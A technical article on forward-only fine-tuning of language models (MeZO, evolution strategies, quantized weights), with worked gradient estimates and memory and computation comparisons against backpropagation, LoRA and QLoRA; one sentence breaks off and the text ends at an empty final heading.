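# Forward-only fine-tuning of language models on inference hardware and quantized weights

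## How a model can be fine-tuned without backpropagation

Forward-only fine-tuning is a family of methods that change a trained language model by running it many times with small random changes to its weights and keeping the changes that score well. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. Fine-tuning adjusts them after the main training so that the model does a particular job better, such as sorting reviews by sentiment or solving arithmetic puzzles. Almost all fine-tuning relies on backpropagation, which works backwards through the model to find out how each weight affects the error. Forward-only methods skip that computation and require only running the model and changing its weights. They can therefore work on machines built only to serve models to users, and on weights already compressed to 8, 4 or 2 bits, but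 they need many more runs than backpropagation does.

Most of the literature builds on two designs. MeZO (memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer), introduced in 2023, compares two opposite random changes to the model at each update. Evolution strategies (ES) are older and compare a population of randomly changed models. Both are zeroth-order methods, which use only values of the loss or reward and never compute a derivative.

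### What backpropagation computes and what it must keep

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. The model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, and the result y = Wx, after some further arithmetic, becomes the input of the next layer. These intermediate vectors are called activations. Training also requires a loss, a single number that measures how bad the output was. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

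The gradient contains one slope per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Moving every weight a small step against its slope lowers the loss. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one sweep by applying the chain rule from the last layer to the first. When the sweep reaches a layer y = Wx, it has already computed δ, which holds the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of y, so the slope for the weight Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ.

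That formula causes the memory problem because it contains x, the layer's input from the forward pass. The machine must keep x until the backward sweep reaches that layer, or compute it again. A server that only answers requests can discard x as soon as it has y. Training needs x for every layer and every token in the batch, plus a gradient as large as the model, and Adam, the most common optimizer, adds two running averages per weight. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, the paper that introduced MeZO, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured training memory at up to twelve times that of inference. *AGZO* (2026), a paper on a later method of the same type, attributes most of the training memory to the stored activations.

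Quantized weights add another difficulty because they can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Quantization stores each weight as a small integer code and gives each group of weights a shared real number, the quantization scale. The weight used in the forward pass is the code times the scale (some formats also add an offset). With a scale of 0.02, the code 53 stands for 1.06 and the code 54 for 1.08, with nothing in between. An 8-bit code can take 256 values, a 4-bit code 16 and a 2-bit code only four. Rounding to the nearest code has zero slope almost everywhere, so the slope provides no information, and an ordinary gradient step is usually much smaller than the gap between adjacent codes. The forward pass runs on the codes as they are, so scoring a changed model is no harder with quantized weights than with ordinary ones, but changing the codes requires its own update rules.

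### The two-point estimate

The obvious way to estimate the slope of the loss using only forward passes is to raise one weight a little, run the model, lower the weight, run the model again, and divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two settings. This takes two runs per weight, so a single update to a model with a billion weights would take two billion runs. In *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, Spall (1992) instead moved all the parameters at once. His method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), needs only two measurements per update, regardless of the number of parameters.

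In the form that MeZO uses, one draws a random vector z with an entry for every weight, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One then picks a small number ε and computes

ĝ = (L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)) / (2ε) × z

where w is the vector of weights and L the loss. The quotient is a single number, the slope of the loss along the line that passes through w in the direction z. Multiplying it by z turns that one number into an estimate for every weight.

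It is not obvious that this should resemble the gradient. A Taylor expansion shows why it does. Write g for the true gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives:

L(w ± εz) = L(w) ± ε(z·g) + ½ε²(zᵀHz) ± terms in ε³

Subtracting one side from the other cancels L(w) and the second-order term. After division by 2ε, what remains is z·g, the sum of every weight's slope times its random entry, with an error of order ε². The estimate for weight i is therefore about

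zᵢ(z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + …) = zᵢ²gᵢ + (the sum of zᵢzⱼgⱼ over all other weights j)

Over many draws of z, the square zᵢ² averages to 1 because the entries have variance 1, and each product zᵢzⱼ averages to 0 because the entries are independent and as often negative as positive, which leaves only gᵢ. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes the estimate as almost unbiased for this reason, with a remaining bias proportional to the square of the perturbation size. In any single draw, though, the slopes of all the other weights add noise to the estimate for weight i. With billions of weights this noise is very large, so the method needs many steps.

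The papers differ in two ways that can confuse a reader. First, Spall's original formula divides by zᵢ, while MeZO multiplies by it. Spall recommends entries of +1 or −1, for which both operations give the same result. He rules out normally distributed entries because they can be very close to zero, and dividing by them can produce extremely large values, a problem that multiplying avoids. Second, *AGZO* writes MeZO with a one-sided difference, L(w + εz) − L(w), but the algorithm that Malladi and colleagues published uses a two-sided difference. Only the two-sided version cancels the second-order term.

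The gradient estimate can be worked out by hand for a loss with two weights, such as L(w₁, w₂) = w₁² + 3w₂². At w = (2, 1), the loss is 7 and the true gradient is (4, 6). With ε = 0.1 and a random draw of z = (1.2, −0.4), the two perturbed settings are (2.12, 0.96), with a loss of 7.2592, and (1.88, 1.04), with a loss of 6.7792. The difference between the losses is 0.48, and dividing it by 2ε = 0.2 gives 2.4. The gradient estimate is 2.4z = (2.88, −0.96).

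This is a poor estimate of the gradient, with the wrong sign for the second weight, but averaging over the possible draws corrects it. If the entries are ±1, there are four equally likely draws. The draws (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both produce the estimate (10, 10), while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both produce (−2, 2). The mean of the four estimates is (4, 6), which is exactly the gradient.

A bad estimate is also less harmful than it looks. The update moves the weights along z in whichever direction reduces the loss on that batch, so a small enough step does not raise that loss, even when it moves some weights the wrong way. At worst, the loss is flat along z and the step achieves nothing.

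### MeZO's loop, step by step

A naive implementation of the estimate stores a copy of z, which is as large as the model. Malladi and colleagues instead store only a seed, the short number from which a pseudorandom generator starts. The generator is deterministic, so the same seed always yields the same sequence, and the loop can regenerate z entry by entry whenever it is needed. One MeZO update runs as follows, with the weights from the example in brackets.

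1. Pick a batch of training examples and a seed.
2. Start the generator from the seed, go through the weights and add εz to them in place, overwriting the old values (2.12, 0.96).
3. Run a forward pass on the batch and record the loss (7.2592).
4. Restart the generator from the same seed and add −2εz, which carries the weights past their starting point to the opposite side (1.88, 1.04).
5. Run a forward pass on the same batch and record the loss (6.7792).
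6. Restart the generator and add εz, which brings the weights back to where they began (2, 1).
7. Subtract the second loss from the first and divide by 2ε (2.4).
8. Restart the generator a last time and subtract from each weight the learning rate times 2.4 times its entry of z.

With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights end at (1.856, 1.048) and the loss falls from 7 to about 6.74. A step with the true gradient at the same learning rate would have lowered it to 4.71. The difference gives some idea of how much less the loss falls without a backward pass, even with only two weights.

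The loop never holds more than one full set of weights, though in practice the code perturbs a whole weight matrix at a time for speed, so it also needs spare memory for the largest matrix. Updates differ only in their seed and the number from step 7, so the record of a run is small. Malladi and colleagues calculate that a seed and 20,000 such numbers, which take up less than 0.1 megabytes in total, are enough to rebuild a fine-tuned model of 66 billion parameters from the original. An adapter for the same model takes up 38 megabytes with LoRA, a popular method that adds a pair of small matrices to a weight matrix instead of changing the matrix itself. Rebuilding the model only requires repeating step 8 for each update, without forward passes or training data.

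Step 6 is meant to restore the original weights, but *ZOCheck* (2026), a paper on saving the state of such runs, notes that it may not do so exactly. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so adding, subtracting and adding again can return a different value from the starting one. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026) counts four complete rewrites of the weights per update (steps 2, 4, 6 and 8), which serving software was not designed to handle. The same paper traced the ancestry of 22 later methods with public code and found that 18 descend from MeZO, so both problems have spread to later methods.

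### Evolution strategies and the population of two

ES apply the same idea to more than two perturbed models. One draws n random vectors z₁ to zₙ, adds each of them, multiplied by a noise scale σ, to a copy of the weights, and lets every perturbed model do the task. Each earns a score R, higher being better. The estimate is

ĝ = (R₁z₁ + R₂z₂ + … + Rₙzₙ) / (nσ)

and the weights move a small step in that direction. Perturbations that scored well pull the weights towards themselves with more force than those that scored badly. The number n is the population size. (Papers on ES usually write ε for the random vector that MeZO calls z, and σ for the scale that MeZO calls ε.)

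MeZO is the special case of evolution strategies in which the population has two members and the second perturbation is the negative of the first. Substituting z and −z into the formula gives (R₊ − R₋)/(2σ) × z, which is the two-point estimate with its sign reversed, because rewards are maximized and losses are minimized. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states this identity explicitly. *GRZO* (2026), a further successor to MeZO, also treats MeZO as the one-direction, two-sided case of an estimate that averages over many directions.

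The mirror image matters a great deal when the population is this small. Suppose the score in the worked example is minus the loss. The first perturbed model then contributes −7.2592/0.1, or about −72.6, times z, and its mirror image contributes about +67.8 times z. Their average is −2.4 times z, the correct slope, but each term alone is about thirty times too large because it contains the whole loss rather than just the change in loss. With two unrelated perturbations, these large terms would not cancel. They do cancel over a large population, since the random vectors average to zero, and subtracting the mean score from every score removes most of the error immediately.

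Current work on language models takes this second route. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, score a population of 30 without mirroring and convert the scores to z-scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They fold the factor 1/σ into the learning rate. As in MeZO, the program regenerates the noise from seeds. For each seed, it perturbs the model layer by layer, scores it, and subtracts the regenerated noise. With z-scores, a mirrored population of two would no longer reproduce MeZO. The z-scores of two unequal numbers are always +1 and −1, so the update would depend on which side scored better but not on the size of the difference.

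Whether mirrored pairs are worth having depends on what produces the score. Malladi and colleagues tried a one-point estimate in place of pairs and found it less efficient for the same number of forward passes, though they call the test cursory. Ba and colleagues found no advantage for pairs when they trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their explanation seems right to me as far as it goes,

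## Working out the memory a run needs

Fine-tuning a model with backpropagation takes memory for four things: the weights, the gradients, the optimizer states (Adam's running averages) and the activations. *Fine-Tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this breakdown. Text generation adds a fifth, the cache of key and value vectors. Attention in each layer uses a key and a value for every earlier token, and serving software stores them to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

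Whether a run needs the cache depends on how it scores the model. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) notes that fine-tuning passes process a whole batch at once and keep no cache between requests. A MeZO run that measures the loss on given answers therefore doesn't need the cache, but an evolution strategy that grades answers the model generates does.

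### Seven billion parameters, then seventy

The first three items follow from the number of parameters. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of weights and, under backpropagation, another 14 GB of gradients. The two running averages of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, add 28 GB. The total before activations is 56 GB, or 8 bytes per parameter. Training in 32-bit numbers doubles that to 16 bytes. Some published totals use one convention and some the other. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* gives almost 3 TB for tuning BLOOM-176B with Adam, which fits 16 bytes per parameter.

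Activations depend on the input as well. Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, estimate them in bytes as

A = BLND × (2 + 2b(7 + K/H) + (2b + 1)NH/D)

for B sequences of N tokens, L layers, vectors of length D, H attention heads, K key-value heads and b bytes per number. Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has L = 32, D = 4,096 and H = K = 32. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens in 16 bits, the bracket comes to 34 + 80 = 114 and A to 30.6 GB, which brings the whole run to about 87 GB. The 80 comes from the attention scores. Each head computes one score for every pair of tokens, so this part grows with the square of the sequence length.

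A forward-only run needs memory for the weights and the current layer's activations. It uses more if the software doesn't free earlier layers' activations promptly. With only one layer's activations in memory at a time, Llama-2-7B needs about 1 GB on top of its 14 GB of weights. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits shrinks them to 3.5 GB. The quantization scales add about 0.1 GB if each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale, so the run fits in less than 5 GB.

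For a model with 70 billion parameters, backpropagation with AdamW needs 140 GB for weights, 140 GB for gradients and 280 GB for optimizer states. The total of 560 GB would fill seven 80 GB GPUs, without counting activations. Forward-only tuning needs 140 GB for 16-bit weights, which requires two of these GPUs. With 4-bit weights it needs about 36 GB, so it fits on a 40 GB card with about 4 GB of working space.

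### What MeZO saved in 2023, and against what

The best-known measurements come from Malladi and colleagues, who used OPT, an older family of open-weight models from Meta. On one 80 GB Nvidia A100, MeZO could tune the 30-billion-parameter model, while the largest model that backpropagation with Adam could tune had 2.7 billion parameters. For the 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO used 26 GB and backpropagation used 316 GB, a twelvefold saving.

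The baseline was Adam on all the weights, without activation checkpointing or any other memory-saving option. Each GPU processed one sequence at a time from a reading-comprehension dataset averaging 400 tokens. The ratio of backpropagation's memory use to MeZO's varied with the hardware. It was 7 or 8 for the two models small enough for backpropagation on a single GPU, and reached 11 or 12 only for models that needed several. On one GPU, backpropagation on the 2.7-billion-parameter model still took 55 GB, or about 20 bytes per parameter, while MeZO used less than 3 bytes per parameter. Inputs of 400 tokens don't produce enough activations to explain this gap. I suspect the backpropagation runs held most of their numbers in 32 bits and the MeZO runs in 16. If so, part of the twelvefold saving comes from the difference in number format.

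Later measurements put the memory saving closer to a factor of four. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) reports a peak of 12.9 GiB for MeZO and 50.9 GiB for AdamW on LLaMA2-7B, and 16.5 GiB against 63.6 GiB on Qwen3-8B (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). *AGZO* also reports a saving of roughly a factor of four. The 8-byte count predicts this ratio when activations are small, because one copy of the weights replaces four arrays of the same size.

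Activations can widen the gap considerably on small models with large batches. Malladi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million parameters, processing 16 sequences at a time, used 0.33 GB of memory beyond its weights for inference and 24 GB for backpropagation.

### LoRA, checkpointing and QLoRA

Few people with a small machine would fine-tune all the weights with AdamW and store every activation. *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for comparing forward-only methods only with standard backpropagation and leaving out checkpointing. Practitioners have three well-established ways to save memory, each of which reduces a different part of the total.

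LoRA shrinks the gradients and optimizer states. The adapters that *Dominant-Layer ZO* uses on LLaMA2-7B have 20 million parameters, so with AdamW in 16 bits their gradients and states take about 0.12 GB, compared with 42 GB for full tuning. Most of the activation memory remains, because the error signal must still travel back through every layer to reach adapters throughout the model. Malladi and colleagues measured 158 GB for the 13-billion-parameter OPT with prefix-tuning, which trains a few added vectors at each layer. That is six times what MeZO uses, and they found LoRA's memory use similar to prefix-tuning's. In *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026), a method called IA3 trains only about 0.003% of the parameters, yet its peak memory of 32 GB is among the highest in the comparison.

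Activation checkpointing reduces the activation memory that remains with LoRA. *Know What You Need* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the forward pass keeps only selected activations and the backward pass recomputes the others from the nearest one kept. This adds a second forward pass. If the software keeps only the input of each layer of Llama-2-7B, then for 2,048 tokens it stores 32 arrays of 2,048 × 4,096 numbers, or 0.54 GB. Recomputing the activations one layer at a time takes about another 1 GB, so activation memory falls from 30.6 GB to about 1.5 GB.

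Katti and colleagues assume a scheme that uses more memory, keeping the full activations of √L layers, and still find that MeZO's memory advantage falls to a factor of about 2 at moderate sequence lengths. Their baseline is plain gradient descent without optimizer states, so most of the remaining difference comes from storing the gradient, which is as large as the weights and which LoRA also nearly eliminates.

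QLoRA goes further by training LoRA adapters on top of a model whose own weights stay frozen in 4 bits. For Llama-2-7B and one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the estimates in GB are:

| Method | Weights | Gradients and AdamW states | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, all weights | 14 | 42 | 30.6 | 86.6 |
| The same, with checkpointing | 14 | 42 | 1.5 | 57.5 |
| LoRA, no checkpointing | 14 | 0.1 | up to 30.6 | up to 44.7 |
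| LoRA, with checkpointing | 14 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 15.6 |
| Forward-only, 16-bit weights | 14 | 0 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| QLoRA, with checkpointing | 3.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Forward-only, 4-bit weights | 3.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The totals leave out temporary buffers and the output probabilities, so a difference of half a gigabyte could disappear in practice. They still show that forward-only tuning has little memory advantage over checkpointed LoRA at this length, and that QLoRA needs far less memory than MeZO on 16-bit weights. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites QLoRA as tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU. MeZO would need 130 GB for the 16-bit weights alone. *EDGE-LLM* (2024) objects that tuning Llama-70B with QLoRA still takes a 40 GB A100, but 35 GB of that is the 4-bit weights, which a forward-only run also has to hold.

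Shang and colleagues report that QZO, their forward-only method for 4-bit models, cuts memory by a factor of more than 18 compared with full fine-tuning in 16 bits, but QLoRA would achieve most of the same reduction.

MeZO does much better in measurements by Katti and colleagues. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with four sequences at a time, backpropagation on Qwen3-0.6B peaked at 24.01 GB, while MeZO tuned Qwen3-4B in 12.45 GB and reached a higher accuracy, 82.0% against 78.2%. Restricting backpropagation to 1% of the weights saved only 12 to 13% of the memory. But the weights and gradients of a 0.6-billion-parameter model take less than 5 GB even in 32 bits, so most of the 24 GB must be activations and other working memory, which checkpointing is meant to reduce. They list no run of checkpointed LoRA on the 4-billion-parameter model, the obvious alternative to MeZO, and I would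 expect it to fit in roughly the same memory.

### Batch size and sequence length

Forward-only memory also grows with the input, though more slowly. In *ZO2*, a paper on tuning very large models with one GPU, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured MeZO on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT in 32 bits. One sequence of 2,048 tokens took 8.9 GB, and eight took 27.5 GB. One sequence of 8,192 tokens took 32.5 GB, nearly three times as much as one of 4,096. At 8,192 tokens, the attention scores of a single layer with 32 heads occupy 8.6 GB, and the software may hold more than one copy.

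However, a large batch need not take much extra memory. The loss on a batch is an average, so a forward-only run can process the sequences one at a time and add up the losses, provided it uses the same perturbation throughout. Backpropagation can also process them one at a time by adding up the gradients, which are small with LoRA. The memory needed for a long sequence is harder to avoid, since both methods have to fit at least one sequence.

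Katti and colleagues put MeZO's memory advantage for Llama-2-7B with 32,768 tokens at up to 25 times (their formula gives nearly 30 with the values they list), or about 5 times with checkpointing. Both figures assume that the software stores every attention score. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, recomputes the scores instead of storing the full matrices. Without the score term, the same formula gives an advantage of about 10 times, or 3 times with checkpointing.

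The gap with LoRA is even narrower. With FlashAttention and a checkpoint at each layer, LoRA would need about 27 GB for those 32,768 tokens, and forward-only tuning would need about 19 GB. With 4-bit weights, the estimates are 17 GB for QLoRA and 8 GB for forward-only tuning. Long inputs are therefore where forward-only tuning keeps a substantial memory advantage over QLoRA, roughly a factor of two here, because checkpoint memory grows with every token and a forward pass needs no checkpoints.

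### Keeping the weights in ordinary memory

Without gradients, optimizer states and most activations, most of the memory a run needs is for the weights. They don't all have to be on the GPU at once. Offloading keeps them in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and usually larger, and copies each layer to the GPU when the computation reaches it. However, copying is slow compared with computing.

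Forward-only tuning suits offloading better than backpropagation does. Backpropagation needs each layer on the GPU twice per update, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and may have to move activations too. ZO2, a system by Wang and colleagues, needs each layer there only once per update, because it runs both perturbed forward passes through a layer while that layer is on the GPU. The new weights depend on a number that is available only after the last layer, when the earlier layers have already left the GPU. The system therefore stores that number with the state of the random generator and updates each layer the next time it arrives. While the GPU computes one layer, the system uploads the next and sends the previous one back.

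With 16-bit weights and one sequence of 2,048 tokens, this scheme cut the GPU memory needed for the 30-billion-parameter OPT from 63.9 GB to 8.9 GB, and the 175-billion-parameter model ran in 18 GB. Wang and colleagues claim almost no loss of speed. That holds up to 13 billion parameters, where throughput fell by about 6%, but at 30 billion it fell by 20%, from 641 to 514 tokens per second. The largest model ran at 37 tokens per second, so one sequence took nearly a minute. It also needs about 350 GB of ordinary memory for its weights. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on seven tasks was identical to MeZO's, as expected, since offloading only changes where the weights are stored.

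### What brings the memory back

Adding momentum is the easiest way to lose the memory saving. An optimizer such as Adam stores two arrays of running averages, each the size of the weights, which raises the memory for a 7-billion-parameter run in 16 bits from 14 GB to 42 GB. *AdaMeZO* (2026) points out that this overhead is relatively small beside the memory backpropagation uses, but multiplies the memory of a zeroth-order run. Malladi and colleagues avoid storing the averages by recomputing them from the saved seeds and slopes, which takes time but needs no more forward passes.

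Storing the noise instead of regenerating it takes as much memory as another copy of the model for each perturbation. Even when MeZO regenerates the noise from seeds, it needs extra memory the size of the largest weight matrix, which is 0.86 GB for the 66-billion-parameter OPT. Keeping a clean copy of the weights to undo rounding errors after each perturbation would double the memory needed for the weights.

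Tuning fewer weights saves little memory. When *Dominant-Layer ZO* restricted MeZO to one layer of LLaMA2-7B, peak memory fell only from 12.92 to 12.83 GiB, because the forward pass still uses the whole model.

When the score depends on generated text, the cache of past tokens can take more memory than everything else. In each of its 32 layers, Llama-2-7B stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each for every token, which comes to about 0.52 MB per token in 16 bits. One answer of 2,048 tokens needs 1.1 GB, and 64 answers generated side by side need 69 GB, about five times as much as the weights. The cache is smaller in models where several attention heads share keys and values. Using 8 key-value heads instead of 32, for example, cuts it to a quarter. Training with backpropagation also needs this memory whenever it uses answers that the model has just generated.

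An evolution strategy can also multiply the memory needed for weights, if it holds its perturbed models in memory together to score them in parallel. Thirty full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take 420 GB, while thirty LoRA adapters of 40 MB each take 1.2 GB and can share one copy of the model.

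## Working out the computation and time a run needs

The computation in a run is the computation per step multiplied by the number of steps. The time is that total divided by the speed the hardware actually reaches. A forward-only step takes less computation than a step of full backpropagation, but a forward-only run normally needs so many more steps that it takes more computation overall.

### The cost of one step

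In a forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass requires about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations) per parameter per token. The backward pass does two matrix multiplications of the same size in each layer. One combines the slopes δ with the layer's inputs x to get the slopes for the weights, and the other multiplies δ by the weights to get the slopes that the layer below needs. Each adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a backpropagation step takes 6 in total, including the forward pass, while MeZO's two forward passes take 4. For a model with 7 billion parameters and one sequence of 2,048 tokens, backpropagation takes 86 trillion FLOP per step and MeZO takes 57 trillion. These figures exclude attention scores, which add no more than about 8% to either method for Llama-2-7B at this length.

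At equal batch size, a two-point run therefore uses more computation than backpropagation once it needs more than 1.5 times as many steps. LoRA and checkpointing move this threshold:

| Method | FLOP per parameter per token | Steps a two-point run can take for each step of this method |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, all weights | 6 | 1.5 |
| The same, with checkpointing | 8 | 2 |
| LoRA, no checkpointing | 4 | 1 |
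| LoRA, with checkpointing | 6 | 1.5 |

LoRA saves 2 FLOP because frozen weights need no gradients of their own, and checkpointing adds 2 because it runs the forward pass a second time. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) cites a recurrent network in which checkpointing cut memory use by up to 95% but increased computation by 33%, the same increase as from 6 FLOP to 8.

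Measured times don't follow these counts exactly. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) timed small networks of up to 100 layers and found that backpropagation mostly took 4 to 5 times as long as running the network alone, rather than 3 times. MeZO's noise generation and weight rewrites also take the same time regardless of batch size. When Malladi and colleagues halved the batch from 16 sequences to 8 on the 30-billion-parameter OPT, the time per step fell only from 5.9 to 4.3 seconds.

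### Why the number of steps grows with the model

Backpropagation computes billions of partial derivatives with roughly as much computation as three forward passes. The review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) describes this as the cheap gradient principle, under which computing a full gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, however many parameters there are.

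Two forward passes give the slope along only one random vector, z, and the noise in the resulting two-point estimate, ĝ, grows with the number of weights, d. The squared length of z is about d, and the square of the slope averages |g|², the squared length of the true gradient. The squared length of ĝ therefore averages about d|g|². With 7 billion weights, ĝ is typically about 84,000 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to that gradient.

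A long, noisy estimate forces small steps. If the weights move by −ηĝ, where η is the learning rate, the loss changes by about

−η(g·ĝ) + ½η²(ĝᵀHĝ)

The first term is the progress, which averages −η|g|². The second is the effect of curvature, which can cancel the progress if the step is too long. If the loss curves by at most λ in any direction, this term averages at most ½η²λd|g|². The best learning rate is then 1/(λd), and the loss falls by |g|²/(2λd) per step. With the true gradient, the best rate is 1/λ and the loss falls by |g|²/(2λ), which is d times as much. Taken literally, this means a model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion times as many steps as it would with the true gradient.

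Averaging several estimates doesn't avoid this. Malladi and colleagues prove that with n random directions the factor d becomes (d + n − 1)/n, so ten directions allow a learning rate about ten times as large, but each step needs ten times as many forward passes. They compared 1, 4 and 16 directions on RoBERTa-large with a fixed total of 10,000 forward passes and found only small differences. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, accuracy was 89.6%, 89.5% and 90.4%, respectively.

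### Low effective rank

MeZO tunes models of this size in 20,000 steps, so it isn't slowed down by a factor of billions. Malladi and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. The calculation above assumed that the loss might curve by λ in every direction. A trained network's loss seems to curve strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the others, so moving the wrong way along those others does little harm.

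In the formula, the harmful term for a two-point estimate is ½η²(z·g)²(zᵀHz). The factor zᵀHz averages to the trace of H, which is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Apart from a small correction, the slowdown is therefore not d but

r = (sum of all curvatures) / (largest curvature)

This ratio is the effective rank, r. If 100 directions had a curvature of 1 and all the others had a curvature of 0, r would be 100 regardless of the model's size.

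The theory doesn't give a value for r, and measuring it on a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. Malladi and colleagues assume that r is low, citing studies of other networks in which most curvatures cluster around zero. But r may be high even if most curvatures are close to zero. If the remaining 7 billion directions each had a curvature of 10⁻⁸, they would add 70 to the sum and r would be 170. At 10⁻⁶ they would add 7,000, so curvatures far too small to matter individually can together slow the run by a factor of thousands.

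Better, though indirect, evidence suggests that the number of weights being tuned does not set the speed. Malladi and colleagues compared full tuning, LoRA and prefix-tuning over the first 5,000 steps on two tasks and found similar speeds, although LoRA and prefix-tuning train far fewer weights. They also assume that the model has in effect already trained on something close to the new task, and to arrange this they phrase each example as a prompt whose next word is the answer. Without the prompt, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 51.9% on SST-2, little better than guessing, and from 66.7% to 19.5% on TREC, which sorts questions into six types. The favourable curvature therefore comes from adapting a pretrained model to a task close to its earlier training. Training from scratch lacks this advantage, and one pretraining run on integer weights needed 180 times the GPU-hours of backpropagation.

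Even with the prompt, a step count that is independent of the number of weights can still be large. MeZO took 32 times as many steps as backpropagation on the OPT models and 100 times as many on RoBERTa-large, and Malladi and colleagues note that its accuracy could still improve with more steps.

### Half the GPU-hours, or 46 times the computation

Two published comparisons of MeZO and backpropagation seem to contradict each other. Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO needs as little as half the GPU-hours of backpropagation. In the QZO paper, Shang and colleagues list 9.91 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for MeZO and 2.17 × 10¹⁶ for backpropagation when tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT on SST-2, which is about 46 times as much computation for MeZO.

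The two papers agree on the ratio of MeZO's FLOP to backpropagation's. Malladi and colleagues ran MeZO for 20,000 steps with 16 sequences per step, and backpropagation for 625 steps with 8. MeZO took 32 times as many steps with twice the batch size and two thirds of the computation per token, so it used about 43 times as much computation in total. Shang and colleagues ran MeZO with the official code and used a batch size of 8 for backpropagation. They don't state how many steps backpropagation took, but 625 would produce nearly the ratio they list.

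The saving appears only in GPU-hours, and only for some model sizes. Malladi and colleagues measured the time per step on 80 GB A100s with MultiRC, the reading-comprehension dataset from their memory tests. Multiplying by the number of GPUs and steps gives:

| OPT model | MeZO: GPUs | MeZO: GPU-hours | Backpropagation: GPUs | Backpropagation: GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
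| 2.7B | 1 | 7.8 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 13B | 1 | 15 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 30B | 1 | 33 | 8 | 63 |
| 66B | 4 | 276 | 20 | 292 |

When backpropagation fits on one GPU, it needs about a thirtieth of MeZO's GPU-hours, close to what the FLOP count predicts. The "2×" comes only from the 30-billion-parameter model. At about 400 tokens per sequence, MeZO ran that model at roughly 130 trillion FLOP per second, about 40% of the A100's rated 16-bit peak. Backpropagation ran at about 1.6 trillion per GPU, or half a percent of the peak. It processed one sequence per GPU and split the weights, gradients and optimizer states across eight GPUs, so the GPUs probably spent most of their time exchanging data. Malladi and colleagues say the time saving isn't inherent to the algorithm and depends heavily on the implementation.

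Checkpointed LoRA would avoid most of that traffic. The 30-billion-parameter model's 16-bit weights take up 60 GB, which leaves room on an 80 GB card for adapters and checkpoints. If LoRA needed the same 625 steps and ran as fast as MeZO did, the job would take about 46 minutes instead of 33 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it would still finish in under 8 hours.

Even with the extra computation, MeZO did not match backpropagation's accuracy on every task. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the best MeZO variant beat backpropagation or came within one percentage point of it on 7 of 11 tasks. But it scored 69.6% on CB, a small natural language inference dataset, where backpropagation scored 83.9%. On WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, MeZO scored 61.1% and backpropagation scored 70.1%.

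### QZO's FLOP count

The table by Shang and colleagues also lists 8.19 × 10¹³ FLOP for QZO on the same model and task, less than a ten-thousandth of MeZO's figure. They attribute the saving to QZO tuning only the quantization scales, less than 1% as many parameters as MeZO tunes. But both of QZO's forward passes still use every weight, whether or not it changes.

The total listed for QZO is too low. Processing one token through 6.65 billion parameters takes 1.33 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. QZO ran for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 forward passes, so even with one token per pass it would have used 5.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, more than six times the listed total. With the same batches as MeZO, its forward passes must have used about as much compute as MeZO's, 10¹⁸ FLOP.

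QZO's listed FLOP are probably so low because the counting tool skipped the quantized layers. They are 2% of MeZO's on Llama-2-7B and 7% on Llama-3.1-8B, roughly the output layer's share of each model's computation, and quantization usually leaves that layer alone. On OPT-6.7B, the 0.008% matches the share of the small normalization layers. QZO does save memory, but it needs about as much computation as MeZO, and so also about 46 times as much as backpropagation did in that comparison. Quantized runs can even be slower. *GRZO* reports longer times for its quantized variants than for ordinary 16-bit runs.

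### Forward-only methods against checkpointed backpropagation

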